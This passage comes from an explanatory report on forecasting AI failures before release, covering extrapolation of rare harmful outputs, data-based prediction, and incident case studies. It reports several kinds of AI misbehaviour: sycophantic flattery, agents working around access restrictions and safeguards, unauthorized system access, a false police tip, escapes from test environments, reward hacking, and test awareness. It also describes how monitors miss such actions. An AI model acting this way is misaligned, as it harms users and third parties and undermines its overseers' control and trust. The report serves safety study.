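| Share of queries above a set probability | About 6–7× | About 2,000–11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from a sample of 1,000 | About 20× | About 320× |

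These errors are large, but many of the probabilities were so small that a big ratio made little practical difference. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, so a 50-fold average error means some of the other forecasts were off by several orders of magnitude. The forecast underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

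In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would elicit that information more than half the time. The frequency of such replies is closer to what a developer needs to know than the probability of one particular sentence.

The method also worked in a setting without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical advice, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecasts. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

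A fit to only ten queries is sensitive to which queries are sampled. The larger sets were also small, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but their experiments don't test it.

### Predicting failures from training data

Developers often update a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a chosen dataset. Data with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, can make a model behave badly on other subjects too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict this before training. This could give developers the earliest warning, because they could change the data before creating a faulty model.

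The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on datasets drawn from a pool of 32. Some datasets were harmless, some contained a deliberate flaw, and some mixed flawed examples into ordinary training data. For 16 types of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, the researchers measured how often each model picked the bad answer to 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. The forecaster had to estimate the probability that this rate would increase meaningfully.

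It combines four pieces of information:

- how often this type of failure appeared after fine-tuning in past runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages this failure, according to a language model that reads samples of it
- how strongly the dataset encourages any type of failure
- how often the model already picks the bad answer

The researchers fitted the forecaster on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets it had not seen. It reached an AUROC of 0.80. Leading language models asked to forecast from the data alone, without records of past training runs, scored only 0.48 to 0.65.

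The forecaster's probabilities were also useful. Its Brier score was 0.134, where lower is better. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, and always predicting 22% would have scored 0.172.

Much of this skill may come from recognizing bad datasets. The choice of dataset mattered more than the model or the type of failure, and the forecaster relied almost entirely on how strongly the data encouraged misbehavior in general. The agent monitors had a similar weakness, since they could often recognize a hard task but not predict which attempt at it would fail. A developer could still use the forecast to reject a dataset, but should be more careful about using it to predict which failure will appear.

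Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real training dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining data did better than models trained on the full dataset or a random half of it, and at least as well as models trained on data that a language model had filtered without the forecasts. But the results were mixed in comparison with deleting the same number of examples at random, so the choice of examples may not explain all of the improvement. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

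All the tests used datasets of 1,000 examples and one kind of fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to the much larger training runs that produce a new flagship model. The forecast gives the probability that a tendency will increase, rather than how often users will see it. To estimate a failure rate, the developer would still need to know how people will use the updated model.

### When tomorrow's users differ from today's

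Deployment Simulation assumes that future conversations will resemble recent ones, and Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the sample. The GPT-5.4 trial supports this assumption over a couple of months, and the WildChat test suggests that ordinary chat failures can remain roughly predictable for longer. Neither result covers a sudden change in what a model can do.

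People may respond to a better model by giving it harder or more personal tasks. A simulation based on old conversations can't include requests that nobody thought to make of the old model. It also stops after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but their simulated users may not adapt as real people do.

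Failures caused by attackers are harder to forecast because attackers look for whatever still works. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries from the same source as their sample, and none of the simulated attackers adjusted to the model's replies. Real attackers can share methods that work, and the proportion of dangerous queries may then rise far above the forecast.

Long agent sessions cause a different problem. By turn 2 of a chat, the old model has written only one reply, but after hundreds of agent steps it has written much of the context, chosen which files to open and perhaps made mistakes that the new model would have avoided. Earlier replies in the context influence a model, so the new model may behave differently in a session it has run from the start.

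The simulation also needs realistic tool responses. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the code, past tool responses and the original session.

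OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more recent simulation, using 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, versus 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the comparison seems fairly robust. The rate of 34 in 54,218 is a weaker forecast for customers, whose tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

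A developer can account for some of these changes by forecasting each type of use separately. In the example with coding and emotional support, it could calculate the overall rate for support shares of 5%, 10% and 15%, then check which share is closest to actual use. This won't cover new types of use. For those, the developer could release the model to a small group first, rerun the simulation with their conversations, and repeat the forecast as more people use the model. At a failure rate of 5 per 100,000, the developer would need about 200,000 conversations to expect ten failures, so a small trial would reveal new types of use well before it gave a reliable failure rate for them.

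## Three incidents and the signals that preceded them

Researchers can test a monitor on thousands of recorded cases, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely on whatever test results and complaints it has at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes in which their models behaved in unintended ways, and these give some idea of what each company knew beforehand.

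A developer may fail to foresee a breakdown because there was no signal, because nobody measured the signal, or because someone measured it but gave more weight to other evidence. More monitoring helps only when a signal went unmeasured. If the developer saw the signal and overruled it, it needs a better way of making the decision. If there was no signal, it can only limit the damage. It can be hard to tell which explanation applies, because the companies wrote most of the record themselves after they knew what had gone wrong.

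### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Tests and a small trial with users look good, but some expert testers feel that something is off. OpenAI decides to launch. |
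| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout begins. |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete. |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes from early use and feedback that the behavior is unacceptable. Late that night, it changes the system prompt to reduce the problem. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |

OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to make its first correction, and about five to remove the update.

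Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy was a foreseeable problem, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. A dedicated test would probably have detected the change, which became clear within two days of ordinary use.

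OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of users on the old version. These users seemed to like the update. But people often enjoy flattery, so the results may have improved because the model had become more sycophantic. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the A/B test partly measured something the model had been trained to increase. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

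The expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, provided a better signal. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to check, and nobody measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided that the positive user results mattered more. It later called this the wrong decision.

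The testers were uneasy before the full release, but users in the A/B test were already talking to the sycophantic model. Their unease was both a warning about the release and a detection of an existing flaw.

To judge whether OpenAI should have listened, we would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its account doesn't include the testers' opinions of the others. Even if the April update was one of the five and the testers had approved the other four, that would be weak evidence that they rarely object to good updates. Testers who wrongly objected to half of all good updates would still have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of approving four in a row. At five updates a year, OpenAI would need about 12 years to collect the 59 healthy cases that Gao's calculation requires for a 5% limit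 on false alarms.

A developer can't wait that long, but it can respond in a way that does little harm if the testers are wrong. For example, an extra week of trials with volunteers would delay a good update only slightly. OpenAI has since proposed an optional early testing phase of this kind. It has also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Blocking launches would prevent more failures like this one, but it would also hold back some good updates, and we have no data to estimate how many.

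### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company describes how this limited use revealed failures that its existing tests had not captured. The account gives only a rough timeline:

- Around May 20, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry.
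- On a date it does not give, OpenAI paused access because of the failures.
- Several weeks before July 20, it began to restore limited access with new safeguards.
- On July 20, it published the account.

Without the dates of the first failure and the pause, outsiders can't calculate how long the failures continued before OpenAI acted.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had been told to share its results only on Slack. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead, getting past a restriction on outside access to do it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt.

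OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, so their records gave little indication that this model would keep trying. Many safety controls also judged one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve.

One warning was available before anyone used the model: it would be working for much longer than the tests covered, like the router bot at turn 45. OpenAI had also acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This was a reason for caution but didn't predict any particular failure, and OpenAI did start with limited, monitored access. The account doesn't show how often longer-running models had entered use without serious problems, so we can't tell how much this warning should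 have raised the estimated risk.

There were also signs during the runs. The model spent about an hour looking for a way past the restriction before it made the public submission, so a monitor that followed the whole run might have given up to an hour's warning. But if the failure began when the model first tried to get past the restriction, the same alarm would have detected the failure rather than predicted it. With the private solutions, the model told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a safeguard. OpenAI does not say when the model made these statements, so they can't be used to estimate a lead time.

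OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better helped them stay within their instructions for longer. Forgetting might therefore be a useful leading indicator, as it was in the compaction experiments. It is unclear from the account whether OpenAI had measured forgetting before the pause.

The evidence best fits a signal that existed but that no one measured. OpenAI does not describe anyone noticing the risk of these particular failures and deciding to accept it. During the pause, the company built tests from the failures and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

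To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But because every situation had already produced a failure, this test can't measure the false-alarm rate. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

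Knowing how often the model keeps trying after an obstacle in healthy runs would be especially useful, because the persistence that led it past a restriction also makes it good at difficult problems. An alarm for repeated attempts could easily interrupt a promising proof, so the monitor has to distinguish an obstacle in the problem from a limit that someone set on purpose.

### Claude on real websites

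Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. The report describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a browsing tool. One case was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

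| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a separate test environment and reached another company's systems. |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review its own cybersecurity tests. |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. |
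| September 9 | Anthropic reports a fourth such incident. |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police about the tip. |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report on unintended actions. |

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The delay from submission to notice was 81 days. The police described it as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and called it "unacceptable".

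The test told Claude to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. In its tip to Philadelphia police, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the killer's description, although the page contained no such description. A monitor that only checked for the prohibited actions could have missed the tip, because the instructions did not clearly prohibit it.

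It is hard to see how anyone could have forecast this tip, because the pages were random and the failure was a single form. Software could still have given a very short warning by checking each form before Claude submitted it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar monitor that the company built in August for other risks. If that monitor detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

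Detection should have been much easier, if Anthropic kept a transcript of the run. In the August account, Anthropic acknowledges a gap in its monitoring of evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review of a random 5% of runs would have only a 5% chance of including the one with the false tip. The best explanation for the long delay is therefore that the signal existed but nobody measured it.

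*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic also had earlier measurements of related behavior. A summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, lists attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. A rate just below that would produce almost 100 cases in every million outputs. Anthropic continued to run some tests with live internet access until October. It may have measured the signal and decided that other considerations outweighed it, but a low rate in one model is not evidence that anyone considered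 the risk of a different model submitting forms and decided to accept it.

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Haiku 4.5 also achieved a perfect score on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, as has every Claude model since. The test includes whether a model resorts to blackmail. The score gave no warning of the false tip because the test measured a different kind of failure.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This resembles the behavior OpenAI described in July in its long-running model, though the similarity is easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This prevents the same failure during those tests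 without requiring anyone to predict it.

### How often the same signs come to nothing

Once people know a model has failed, they can usually find something in the record that looks like a warning. To tell whether it was one, they have to count how often the same sign appeared when nothing went wrong. None of the three accounts includes such a count for its main signal, but Anthropic's search for further cybersecurity incidents comes close to providing one.

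Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

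| | Number | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 481 million | 1 per 120 million transcripts |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 1 per 2.3 million transcripts |

The transcripts of all four incidents contained signs of internet access, and incidents were about 52 times as frequent among transcripts flagged for this sign as among all transcripts. But almost every flagged transcript was free of a serious incident. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read all the flagged ones. Anthropic could use the sign only because a second automated review could narrow the results further.

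The search also shows how the definition of failure affects the count. Anthropic considers the actions in its October report significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. The police tip may therefore have been among the 481 million transcripts without counting as a similar case, or the search may not have included it. Anthropic's description of the search fits either explanation. If the search also counted less severe failures, signs of internet access might look like a better predictor.

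False alarms can also lead people to ignore correct ones. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reviewed the simulated tasks it used for training and found problems in more than 10% of them. Its automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed tasks earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives. These warnings are clear in hindsight, but at the time a reviewer had only the flag and their own judgment of whether it was right. To tell whether the reviewers were careless or the monitors unreliable, we would also need to know how many of the dismissed flags were false.

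Incident records are also biased because they omit many of the warnings that people acted on. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. The discarded version never reached users, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic prevented an incident or responded to a false alarm.
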